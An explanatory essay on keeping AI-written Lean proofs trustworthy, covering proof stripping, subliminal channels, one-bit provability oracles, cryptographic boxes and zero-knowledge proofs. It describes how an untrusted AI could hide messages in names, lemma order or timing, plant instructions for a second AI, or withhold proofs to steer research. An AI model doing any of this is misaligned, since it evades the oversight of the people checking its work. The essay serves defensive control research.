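The kernel accepts a proof term even if the AI has put a sentence of text inside it. A program can easily delete the sentence if the proof never uses it, but the AI could make the proof use it, for instance by proving as an intermediate step that the sentence has 40 characters. The simplest rule is to reject any proof that contains text, unless the theorem itself is about text.

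### Existing tools and what they were for

Lean's exporter, lean4export, writes statements, definitions and proof terms in the kernel's language so that software outside Lean can check them. According to WuProver's *lean4export*, it leaves out some annotations by default because they shouldn't affect the check. It keeps variable names, at least in the format that Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* documents, so renaming them would need another program. The exporter is up to date, with a release from 14 October 2026 listed on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

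The exporter is meant to let people check Lean proofs with outside programs, called *type checkers*, so that they don't have to trust Lean. Type checkers also show the user what they checked, and *Export format* recommends reading that display instead of the exported file. This is sensible advice because exported files can be very long. In Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, the test file for the Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs is 1.5 gigabytes, or half a million pages at 3,000 characters a page, though that includes the library results the proofs rely on.

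In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, counting variants, in languages that included Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Fifteen of them rejected all 97 invalid test proofs. Lean's official kernel took about 11 minutes to check the Navier–Stokes file, and the fastest checker took about 16 seconds, so rechecking a proof after stripping takes very little time. Programmers write these checkers to catch bugs in the official kernel. The checkers do this best when they share no code or design with it. Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to the Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

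Comparator comes closest to the full procedure. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a *challenge* file, in which a trusted person states the theorem, and a *solution* file from someone who may be dishonest. Comparator compiles both in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can do to the computer, and exports them. It then checks that everything used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Users can add nanoda, which is written in Rust, as a second checker.

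The check on axioms would catch an exploit from September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, used a disagreement between two ways of running Lean code to "prove" the theorem. The proof depended on a piece of text containing the words "a truly marvelous proof". Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved, but the list of axioms included an extra one for trusting the compiler.

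Lean's developers built Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems for prizes. Rute had earlier asked for such a tool to evaluate AI systems, grade students, judge competitions and pay bounties. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, calls Comparator the "gold standard" for high-risk cases and treats any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. But malicious there means intended to trick the user about the theorem or damage the computer. The security notes for lean-eval, a benchmark that uses Comparator, likewise concentrate on submitters who escape the sandbox or get credit for a theorem they didn't prove. An AI could attach a persuasive essay to a valid proof and still pass all these checks.

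*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) started a discussion in which Elliot Glazer proposed something very like stripping. Glazer suggested putting a Lean proof inside a virtual machine, converting it there to Metamath, a proof system with much simpler rules, and taking out only the raw formal derivation. Glazer wanted the greatest possible certainty about famous theorems. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow listed an AI that is "good at smooth talking" among the adversaries people might face, and advised them to decide which one they were defending against.

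These tools needed repairs in the summer of 2026. The July kernel bug could also make Comparator accept an invalid proof. Although nanoda did not have that bug, Ramana Kumar wrote a proof that exploited it together with a separate bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports fixes for both bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes another, in which names containing `_nested` could clash with names the kernel creates internally. Names are not supposed to affect the verdict, and replacing them removes one way for an author to exploit such a bug.

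### How much stripping removes

A choice between two options can carry one bit of information, and a choice among n options can carry log₂ n bits. If an AI picks each of 200 names from a list of 1,000 words, each name can carry about 9.97 bits (log₂ 1,000), and together they can carry about 1,990.

Twenty independent lemmas can appear in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The order therefore carries log₂(20!), or about 61, bits of information. If each lemma used the one before it, only one order would work and the order would carry no information.

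The names and the order can together hold about 257 characters of plain text, enough for a short paragraph. Comments can hold far more, since Lean doesn't limit their length. A one-page comment of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits.

But these figures measure how much a message could contain, which is a poor guide to how much it would influence a reader. The name `SafeDose` might carry only ten bits and still persuade someone that a dose is safe, so renaming mainly protects human readers. Sorting the lemmas mainly prevents secret messages, since a message hidden in their order would mean nothing to most people but could reach an accomplice who knew the code, including another AI system that later read the file.

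### What is left

Even the addition theorem has more than one proof. Here are two:

```lean
fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b
fun a b => (Nat.add_comm b a).symm
```

The second proves b + a = a + b and then swaps the two sides. Lean accepts both, and neither contains a name or comment that stripping would remove, so the choice between them can carry one bit. A longer proof has many such choices. If only one line in a hundred of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed a choice between two versions, those choices could carry 130,000 bits, about twice what Terrisse considered too much to accept from a superintelligence.

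In principle, a computer could remove this freedom by replacing each proof with the shortest valid one and breaking ties alphabetically. Once someone has found a proof, only finitely many candidates are shorter, so the search would end. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 symbols drawn from a set of 50, which is too many to search.

A better option is to give a trusted automatic prover the AI's lemma statements, without their proofs, and have it prove each one. The AI would then influence the result only through its choice of lemmas. This works if the gaps between lemmas are small enough for the trusted prover to fill, and Lean's built-in automation can already fill many routine ones.

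Whatever the lemmas are named, a person can read their formal statements and find meaning in them. The same is true of any definitions the AI supplied. Definitions used only inside the proof can't make a false theorem pass, but someone has to review any that appear in the theorem itself.

In an example from Comparator's developers, a challenge asks the solver to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. The solver instead fills the blank with the Riemann hypothesis and proves that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir requires another verifier, possibly a person, whenever solvers supply definitions.

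Neutral names can help that person. The empty definition of `SafeDose` from the first section would become `def d1 (n : Nat) : Prop := True`, which would be unlikely to persuade anyone that a dose was safe. But neutral names also make a definition much harder to follow when it runs to several pages.

### Subliminal channels and reverse firewalls

Cryptographers have studied hidden messages in valid documents for more than 40 years. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1983), Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners planning an escape. The warden will carry their messages only if he can read them. The prisoners agree, but they sign each message so the warden can't forge one.

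Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same message. The prisoners can agree beforehand that one kind of signature means "tonight" and another means "wait". The warden reads a harmless message, confirms that the signature is valid and passes it on. Simmons called this hidden route a *subliminal channel*. A proof checker is in the warden's position when a theorem has several valid proofs.

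*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), by Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, proposes a defence for a user whose own computer might be leaking secrets through the messages it sends. A *reverse firewall* is a separate device that rewrites those messages on their way out. It must keep the protocol working and secure without needing the user's secrets.

ElGamal encryption, a standard method, shows how this can work. To send a message m, the computer picks a random number r and sends the pair

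(gʳ, m · hʳ)

where g and h are public. A compromised computer could choose r to make the pair carry a hidden signal. The firewall therefore picks its own random number s and multiplies the first part by gˢ and the second by hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m · hʳ⁺ˢ).

The recipient can still decrypt m as usual. The exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock, where adding a random number of hours to any starting time gives a random time. So r + s is random whatever r was, and it no longer carries the signal.

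Stripping uses the same idea but usually replaces the AI's choice with a fixed one, such as alphabetical order. Random names would work equally well against hidden messages. Because the kernel does the final check, a faulty stripping program might leave some of the AI's text in place, but it can't get a false theorem accepted.

The method doesn't extend to the structure of a Lean proof. ElGamal has a simple operation that turns any encryption of m into a random encryption of m, but nobody has a comparable operation that turns any Lean proof into a random proof of the same theorem. A few random changes aren't enough, because the author can repeat a hidden message many times so that it survives them.

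### The loss of understanding

Readers who only need to know whether a statement is true lose little when the unchecked content is removed. They wrote or approved the statement, so they already know what it means. For example, an engineer who has proved that a controller stays within its speed limit may never want to read the proof.

Mathematicians usually want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true. William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their real product is human understanding. He observed that people who get their first computer might print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list. He thought the controversy over the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

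In the 1970s, Thurston proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. He blamed this partly on his papers, which were hard to follow without background he had not explained.

Something similar may now be happening with results from AI. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) call results "verified but rootless" when nobody understands them well enough to teach or extend them. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that some people who obtain proofs from AI can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. They also quote Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". These are experienced observers' impressions, and nobody has yet measured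 the decline in seminars.

Keeping the AI's explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it, since many AI-generated results come with long papers. But removing the explanation leaves readers with even less to work from. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. A few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics became roughly half a million lines of formal code and then hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A person reading 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to finish.

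### Who writes the new explanation?

The natural reply is that someone the reader trusts can write a new explanation from the stripped proof. In July 2026, people used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Anyone could verify it with a short calculation, but it looked like what Tao called a "massive miracle". Chuma and colleagues recount that Tao then wrote a "digestion" to try to make sense of it.

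This approach would also remove some mistakes, such as the false factorisation discussed earlier, because an author with only the Lean proof would have no reason to repeat them.

But few people have Tao's ability, and a counterexample is unusually compact. Reading the Fermat proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take five months. A person could write from only the main lemmas, but would still have to judge which ones mattered without names to help.

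A separate AI system could do the work much faster. Explaining a proof is usually easier than finding it, so an older and better understood model might be good enough. It should not be a model trained on human approval, because that training made wrong answers more convincing in Wen's experiments.

The first AI might also try to influence the second by hiding instructions in the proof about what to write, which is another reason to refuse proofs that contain text. Subtler signals are also possible. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a language model on sequences of numbers that another model had written. It picked up the other model's preferences, such as a fondness for owls, even though the researchers had filtered out every visible reference to them. The effect came from training on the numbers, not from reading them, and it depended on both models having the same starting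 point. It would still be prudent to choose an explaining model from a different family and not to train it on the first AI's proofs.

Even an honest author who writes a new explanation of a proof can pass on a misleading emphasis. Suppose a hospital asks for a proof that a drug pump can't exceed its maximum rate. The pump has a software limit and a mechanical stop, either of which is sufficient, but the AI chooses a proof that uses only the software limit. The author accurately reports that the software keeps the rate safe, and the hospital then becomes less careful about maintaining the mechanical stop. Someone could discover the second safeguard by removing the software limit from the assumptions and asking for another proof.

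The new explanation is also unchecked, and its author can make mistakes. It is still an improvement, because an honest author's mistakes don't serve the first AI's purposes. Yu and Jia would also measure how far each summary departs from the full proof, and mark omitted parts with a cryptographic fingerprint so that readers could retrieve and check them. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure lost meaning, and that some proofs may have no summary that is both short and faithful.

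For most research, it would be wasteful to throw away the AI's own explanation. Specialists could read it after they have studied the trusted version and can compare the two. Someone deciding whether to use the pump could do without the explanation.

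## Returning only a yes or no

The person deciding about the pump doesn't need the proof either, since the decision depends only on whether a valid one exists. The strictest design for a verified AI therefore lets nobody see the AI's work. People write the formal statement, the AI sends its proof only to a checker, and the checker returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Someone then destroys the proof. A 1 means that the theorem is provable, but a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof.

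### From the cryptographic box to the provability oracle

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano worried mainly that an AI could affect the outside world through the computer running it. A running computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a system much cleverer than people could do with them. Christiano proposed *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without revealing anything about it except its length. The owner of the key decrypts a single bit, which shows whether the AI's output passed an automatic test. If the AI's activity had any detectable effect outside, an observer could tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

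The test was originally supposed to recognise a provably friendly AI, which the box would then run in place of the dangerous one. Readers objected that nobody knew how to certify an AI as friendly. Christiano agreed that it was probably incredibly difficult and fell back on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) represents the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle. Christiano decided not to let even a valid proof out of the bottle, because it might contain an encoded threat. Instead, a filter would report only whether the genie had found a valid proof.

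Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, reached the same design from a different starting point. In his dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice keeps proposing safer question-answering machines and Bob keeps finding faults in them. Alice suggests asking the AI only which of two policies is better. Bob rejects this because an AI with the wrong goals could use even that single-bit answer to steer the world towards a hostile successor. Alice then limits the AI to using the standard axioms of set theory to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob concedes that this "might actually work".

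The two proposals release the same amount of information, but the later one is safer because its checker stops the AI from giving whichever answer suits it.

### What the safety argument assumes

The argument for the design has three premises:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- People fix the formal statement before the AI starts.
- Nothing leaves the box except the checker's answer.

If all of them hold, the AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can only turn a 1 into a 0, by failing to deliver a proof it could have found.

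Commenters on Christiano's second post argued at length about the checker. One thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out any filter that couldn't be hacked. Others replied that Gödel's result limits programs that search for proofs, whereas a checker only has to go through a proof it is given, which is about as hard as parsing. That reply is right, though the checker could still contain ordinary programming mistakes. One commenter estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have roughly a 90% chance of having no errors.

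A bug in the proof checker would do more damage here than in ordinary use. After Lean's developers repaired the kernel in July 2026, anyone could run an old proof through the new version. The owner of a one-bit box has destroyed the old proofs, so they would have to ask every question again. A sensible precaution would be to put several independently written checkers in the box and return 1 only if they all accept.

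People can undermine the second premise by asking the AI what to ask. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems about how to design a safe AI, Bob answers that this gives it "a rich output channel" again. The AI could then choose a definition of safety that an unsafe design satisfies, like the prosecutor who chose how to investigate.

Of the other ways the AI could get information out, timing is the easiest to overlook. If a 1 could arrive at any second in a ten-minute window, the AI could choose among 600 moments. That choice would carry about 9 bits, and twenty such answers could carry about 185. Christiano's filter prevents this by accepting proofs only during the ten minutes and always reporting at the end. The operators should also count a crash as a 0, or the AI would gain a third possible answer by sending something that makes the checker fail.

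Heat and radio waves are harder to deal with. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that fully homomorphic encryption makes a computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times slower, and gives nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers. OpenAI's model found its Navier–Stokes argument in about 88 hours. With that slowdown, the same run would take between 10 and 10,000 years.

Lysandre Terrisse proposes a faster method in *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026). *Secure multi-party computation* splits a program into shares that look random, and three people compute with them together. In Terrisse's demonstration, a simple simulation called the Game of Life ran at about a third of its normal speed. *FHE Can't Save Us* predicts that this technique would make the overhead about 100 times worse, but that prediction is for adding it to homomorphic encryption, whereas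 Terrisse uses it as a replacement. The method's weakness is that any two of the three people can pool their shares and reconstruct what the protocol is meant to hide.

Terrisse's method also needs no unproved assumption about which mathematical problems are hard. This matters more now that AI systems have begun to attack such problems. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing could not be better "unless AIs succeed in undermining all of our hard problems altogether" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He hoped that, at best, the attacks would increase confidence in the problems behind the new encryption. Known homomorphic schemes rely on lattice problems, the area in which Anthropic's AI found its theoretical attack in November.

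Christiano seems to have lost interest in this part of the design. In a later comment under *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, the commenter, evidently Christiano, doubts that signals leaking from the hardware will be an important part of the problem. The commenter finds even a tenfold slowdown hard to accept and recommends ordinary shielding.

### Influence by withholding

Suppose people ask an AI about twenty theorems and it can prove them all. Because it can deliver or withhold each proof, it can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patterns of yes and no answers, and every yes would be correct. If only twelve of the theorems were provable, it could produce 2¹², or 4,096, patterns.

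How much this matters depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose engineers have twenty designs for a pump, ask the AI about each in turn, and build the first one it proves to meet the safety specification. All twenty meet it, but the AI favours the fourteenth, so it withholds proofs for the first thirteen and delivers one for the fourteenth. The engineers still get a pump that meets the specification, so any harm would have to come from something the specification leaves out. Here the million possible patterns of answers lead to only 21 outcomes, one for each design and one for building nothing.

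The AI can influence its readers much more if each answer determines the next question. In the game of twenty questions, the answers can single out one object from about a million. An AI that decides when to answer yes could use twenty answers to lead a research project to any of about a million outcomes, without giving a false answer.

People can't treat every 0 as a sign of withholding, because some 0s are unavoidable. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a program that he and Adam Yedidia constructed. The program runs forever if a certain strong theory is consistent, but the usual axioms of set theory can't prove that it runs forever. If someone asked whether it does, a box that used those axioms would return 0 however hard the AI tried.

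As with the selective disclosures discussed earlier, asking for both a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation helps, because if both requests return 0, the result means "unknown" and not "false".

### What can be done about it

Releasing every answer after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, prevents the AI from sending information through delay, but the reader must always wait the full time. The AI can still send information by withholding an answer, because the reader can't tell whether it did so deliberately or needed more time.

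Another remedy is for people to write down all twenty questions before they see any answers, so that the AI can't influence which ones they ask. A fixed list is awkward for research, though, because people often need one answer before they know what to ask next. They could instead plan a next question for every possible sequence of answers, but twenty rounds would require 1,048,575 planned questions, too many for anyone to review.

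The list alone wouldn't have protected the engineers, who had all twenty questions from the start. They needed to choose their preferred design first and ask only about that one. The AI could then have stopped them from building it but couldn't have replaced it with another. In general, it seems wise for people to decide beforehand what they will do after a 1 and after a 0, and to go ahead only if they could accept either outcome.

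People can also put the question to several systems and accept a proof from any of them. If each of three systems independently withheld a tenth of its proofs, all three would withhold a given proof only one time in a thousand. But their choices may not be independent. Systems with similar training may withhold proofs in the same cases, and Christiano's commenters thought that very capable systems could coordinate without communicating, by each working out what the others would do.

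Christiano had hoped to prevent this with incentives. The owner would create a fresh copy of the AI for each question, reward it if it delivered a proof and destroy it if it didn't. A copy that cared most about its own reward would have no reason to sacrifice itself for later copies. Christiano eventually gave up on the idea and added a note to the post that reads, "This scheme doesn't work at all." The reason was that nobody could prove that a rational agent would behave that way. A copy might withhold a proof, for example, because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on refusing.

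Tests can still catch crude withholding. Suppose the operators mix in twenty theorems for which they secretly have proofs. An AI that withholds a tenth of its proofs at random would have about a 12% chance of withholding none of those twenty. But an AI that withholds only the one answer it cares about would pass easily, and so would one that could tell which theorems people had already proved.

### Reading out a long answer

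A single bit seems too little to describe a design or a proof, but people can ask more than once. Take the number 91 again, which is 7 × 13, and suppose people want one of these factors as four binary digits. In that form 7 is 0111 and 13 is 1101. They ask for the smaller factor, one digit at a time:

- Does a factor begin with 0? Yes.
- With 00? No, so it begins with 01.
- With 010? No, so it begins with 011.
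- Is it 0110? No, so it is 0111, or 7.

If people ask for the first solution in a fixed order, the AI can't choose between 7 and 13, provided it answers every question as well as it can. But if it withholds the proof for the first question, people conclude that the factor begins with 1 in binary. The AI then answers the remaining questions honestly, and people arrive at 1101, or 13, instead of 7.

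Christiano would use the method to have the AI find the shortest proof of a theorem, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. This search would remove an author's freedom in a stripped proof, but it would take an ordinary computer far too long.

Two questions per binary digit would be slow for a long proof, so Christiano also sketches a faster way. About 40 questions find the length of a proof of up to a trillion digits, by halving the range of possible lengths each time. About 40 more add random conditions, each of which roughly half the remaining proofs satisfy, until only one is left. The filter then lets the AI send that whole proof. This step releases far more than one bit, but if the conditions have worked, the AI knows of only one message that will pass.

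Returning only a yes or no does not protect secrets. Someone with a capable enough box could still extract a factor of a 2,048-bit RSA key in about a thousand questions, so dangerous witnesses remain a problem.

### Proving that the answer is no

The AI was able to replace 7 with 13 because people took its silence to mean that no factor began with 0. If they had insisted on a proof of that, the AI could not have given one, since 7 does begin with 0, and the search would have stopped without a result. The check is trivial for 91, but when the answer is long, the number of candidates is enormous, and there may be no short proof that none of them works.

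A proposal from 2022 therefore replaces the ordinary checker with an *interactive proof*, in which the checker questions the AI and chooses its questions at random. The following small case shows why this helps. Let

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

which is 1 if x or y is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The AI has to convince the checker that the four values of g add up to 3.

1. The AI adds up over y and sends the result, s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
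2. The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 5. The AI now has to justify s(5) = 6.
3. The AI sends t(y) = g(5, y) = 5 − 4y. The checker confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 8, and calculates g(5, 8) without help. The result is −27, and so is t(8).

Now suppose the AI claims that the total is 4. It has to send a different line in the first step, such as 2x + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 must add up to 4. This line meets the true one only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 11 instead of the true value, 6, so the AI has to send a second false line to support the 11. The checker's own calculation will expose that second line unless the random y falls where it crosses the true one. The false claim passes at most about 2% of the time, and a larger range of random numbers makes the chance negligible. The AI must not be able to predict the random numbers,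 or it could choose false lines that cross the true ones at those numbers.

With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ values to add up, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds. If g marks the solutions to a problem, a total of 0 proves there are none, which is the confirmed "no" that the search was missing. Computer scientists have shown that conversations of this general kind can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. These include who wins many board games on boards of any size.

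The checker needs to do little computation, but the AI may need to do a lot. Adding up 2¹⁰⁰ values one at a time would take even a very fast computer too long, and an AI might know a clever reason why no solution exists but still have no quick way to produce the replies. The AI can still withhold an answer by breaking off the conversation, but it can no longer pass its silence off as a "no".

### Is a yes or no worth having?

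In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob accepts that the box might be safe but complains that it is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Yudkowsky's standard is a *pivotal* achievement, one that could protect people from other superintelligent AIs, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he likewise asks for a "pivotal superhuman engineering task". Bob says such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but would advance the AI safety research at Yudkowsky's institute by perhaps a week or a month. Most of that research is thinking of the right theorems, and the researchers rarely stay stuck for long once they know exactly what to prove.

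A comment on Arbital's copy of the dialogue argues that the box is no weaker than a machine that returns solutions, because people can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1 or with 0. The 2022 proposal builds on this and lists what such a box might deliver. Software and hardware that meet a specification seemed clearly possible but probably not pivotal. Molecular machines would be pivotal, if anyone could specify them mathematically. The box might also search for AI designs simple enough for people to understand. Each of these needs a formal specification, so Bob's difficulty remains, but it moves from thinking of theorems to writing specifications.

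The 2026 results support the first half of Bob's prediction. OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems that people had stated long before. The results also show how much a single bit leaves out. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) describes two teams who found AI-assisted proofs of the same result and have since discussed merging their papers. If each team had used a box that returned only a yes or no, both would have received a 1 and had nothing to merge. The second half of the prediction, about safety research, remains untested, because an open problem in mathematics is by definition one whose theorem somebody has already thought of.

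A bare yes or no can still be useful. The announcement that some cryptography in current use has a mathematical weakness was close to a bare yes, and it was enough to make companies hurry their migration. It also let attackers know there was a weakness to find. Engineers who want to know whether a controller can exceed its limit already know what they want to prove, so learning that it has been proved is enough for them to act.

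Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise a broader objection to accepting only machine-checkable proofs from an AI. They consider systems that predict text and might therefore write what a hostile superintelligence would write. They expect this safeguard to fail because people know how to formally verify "almost none of the outputs that we might want". They add that any verification is likely to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person ever sees the output.

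Formal proof has become much more common since 2023, but the first point still holds for most of what people ask of an AI. Nobody has formally specified what makes a good treatment plan or a wise policy. A strict one-bit box largely addresses the second point, because no person sees the proof. Reading out a design digit by digit brings the risk back, since someone will look at the design and build it. Even if the AI had no say in which design came first, that design could be dangerous. Christiano gives the example of a search for cancer cures in which nearly every cure that meets the specification would also wipe out humanity.

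Christiano later raised a doubt about timing. In a comment on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he predicted that companies would deploy AI widely enough to cause a lot of trouble well before a very restricted AI could transform anything. OpenAI's releases fit this prediction, since the company published hundreds of full manuscripts when it could have published a list of theorems marked "proved".

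Another drawback of such a list would have been that, once the proofs were gone, readers could trust a 1 only as much as they trusted whoever ran the box.

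## Zero-knowledge proofs: assurance without the proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check that someone has a valid proof without seeing it, so they don't have to trust whoever ran the box. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) called the evidence that the theorem is true, and that the other party knows a proof, "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)".

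Cryptographers call the party with the secret the *prover* and the party who checks the *verifier*. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) lists the standard requirements. *Completeness* means the verifier accepts true statements. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects false ones, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the statement.

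Cryptographers show that a verifier learns nothing from a conversation with the prover by building a *simulator*, a program that doesn't know the secret but can produce fake records of the conversation that nobody can tell from real ones. The verifier could run the simulator alone, so anything it can work out from a real conversation, it could have worked out without the prover.

### Colouring a network

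Suppose a network has points joined by 100 lines, called edges. The prover knows a way to colour every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The prover wants to convince the verifier of this without revealing the colouring, so the two repeat the following round many times.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours throughout the secret colouring. All the red points might become blue, for instance, and all the blue points red.
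2. The prover makes a *commitment* to the colour of each point. A commitment works like a locked box, because the verifier can't see inside and the prover can't change the contents.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover unlocks the boxes at the two ends of that edge, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

If the network has no such colouring, at least one edge joins two points of the same colour, whatever the prover put in the boxes. The verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such an edge, so a cheating prover survives one round with probability at most 0.99. The chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

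An honest prover reveals nothing about the colouring, because in each round the verifier sees only two different colours in random order. If the prover didn't shuffle the colours before each round, the verifier could combine what it saw in different rounds and reconstruct the whole colouring.

The simulator for this protocol guesses an edge in advance, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and fills the other boxes with anything. If the verifier picks that edge, the simulator keeps the round. Otherwise it erases the round and tries again. It needs about 100 attempts on average for each round it keeps. A recording of the conversation therefore convinces nobody else, because the verifier could have faked it this way. A cheating prover can't use the same method, because it can't erase a failed round in a live conversation.

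*Lecture 13* (Block, 2026) presents a 1986 theorem that extends zero-knowledge proofs from colouring to every statement with a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly. The theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. One such statement is "This theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million symbols." In principle, a computer could translate it into an enormous network that has a three-colouring exactly when the Lean proof exists.

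To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover can lock the boxes for all the rounds at once and use a hash of the boxes to choose the edges. But a cheat can then keep trying new sets of boxes in private until the hash chooses edges that don't expose the cheating. With 1,000 rounds, this would take about 23,000 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. About 8,800 rounds would reduce the chance of success per attempt to 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is too small for retrying to help.

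### Proving Lean theorems this way

Practical systems replace the coloured network with a long list of equations that the secret has to satisfy. For instance, the equation x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. The equation a × b = 91, with a and b whole numbers greater than 1, has a solution only if 91 is composite. The prover shows that it knows numbers satisfying all the equations, but doesn't reveal the numbers.

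Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system of this kind for Lean. The formal statement is public, the proof term is secret, and the equations describe the kernel's check of the proof term against the statement. In their example, Alice wants to convince the world that a secret program is safe, but the proof of its safety might leak the program's source code. With zkPi, she can publish a single short message that anyone can verify.

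Laufer and colleagues tested zkPi on two core Lean libraries. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in the standard library and 14.1% in the mathematical library, within 4.5 minutes per theorem. They note that a zkPi proof is short enough to write in the margin of a book. The NSA later gave the work its annual prize for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*.

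zkPi supports only part of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, removed that limit by running nanoda, the independent Lean checker that Comparator also uses, inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*. This is a simulated computer that produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran a program correctly. One of their test theorems was a + b = b + a:

| | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
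|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | – | 0.0026 seconds | 61 KB |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 957 seconds | 0.28 seconds | 4 KB |

About 840 of the 957 seconds went on a final step that takes the same time however long the Lean proof is, but the other 120 seconds would grow with the proof. Scaling them up by file size gives about a month for the 1.5-gigabyte Navier–Stokes and Euler file, and scaling by checking time gives about a year. Both estimates are crude, and many machines could share the work, but the method is still far from routine use on research proofs.

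As with the one-bit box, hiding the proof is a drawback if the checker turns out to be faulty. Outsiders can't run the Lean proof through the repaired version, so they have to ask the prover for a new zero-knowledge proof. The method also doesn't help with a misleading definition, since the formal statement is public and somebody still has to read it.

### Google's hidden circuits

The best test of this approach so far concerns a human discovery rather than an AI's. Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography with about a tenth of the resources. No existing quantum computer is large enough for such an attack, but the resources required determine how soon one might be.

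*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published in March 2026, gives the new estimate of the resources the attack would need. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the quantum computer would perform. They counted *logical qubits*, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine its running time. One version of the attack needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. They estimated that either version could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

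The zero-knowledge proof covered only the part of the attack that takes the most computation, which is adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. For the version with fewer qubits, Google proved that it had a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The whole attack repeats this addition 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time, for a total of 81 million gates.

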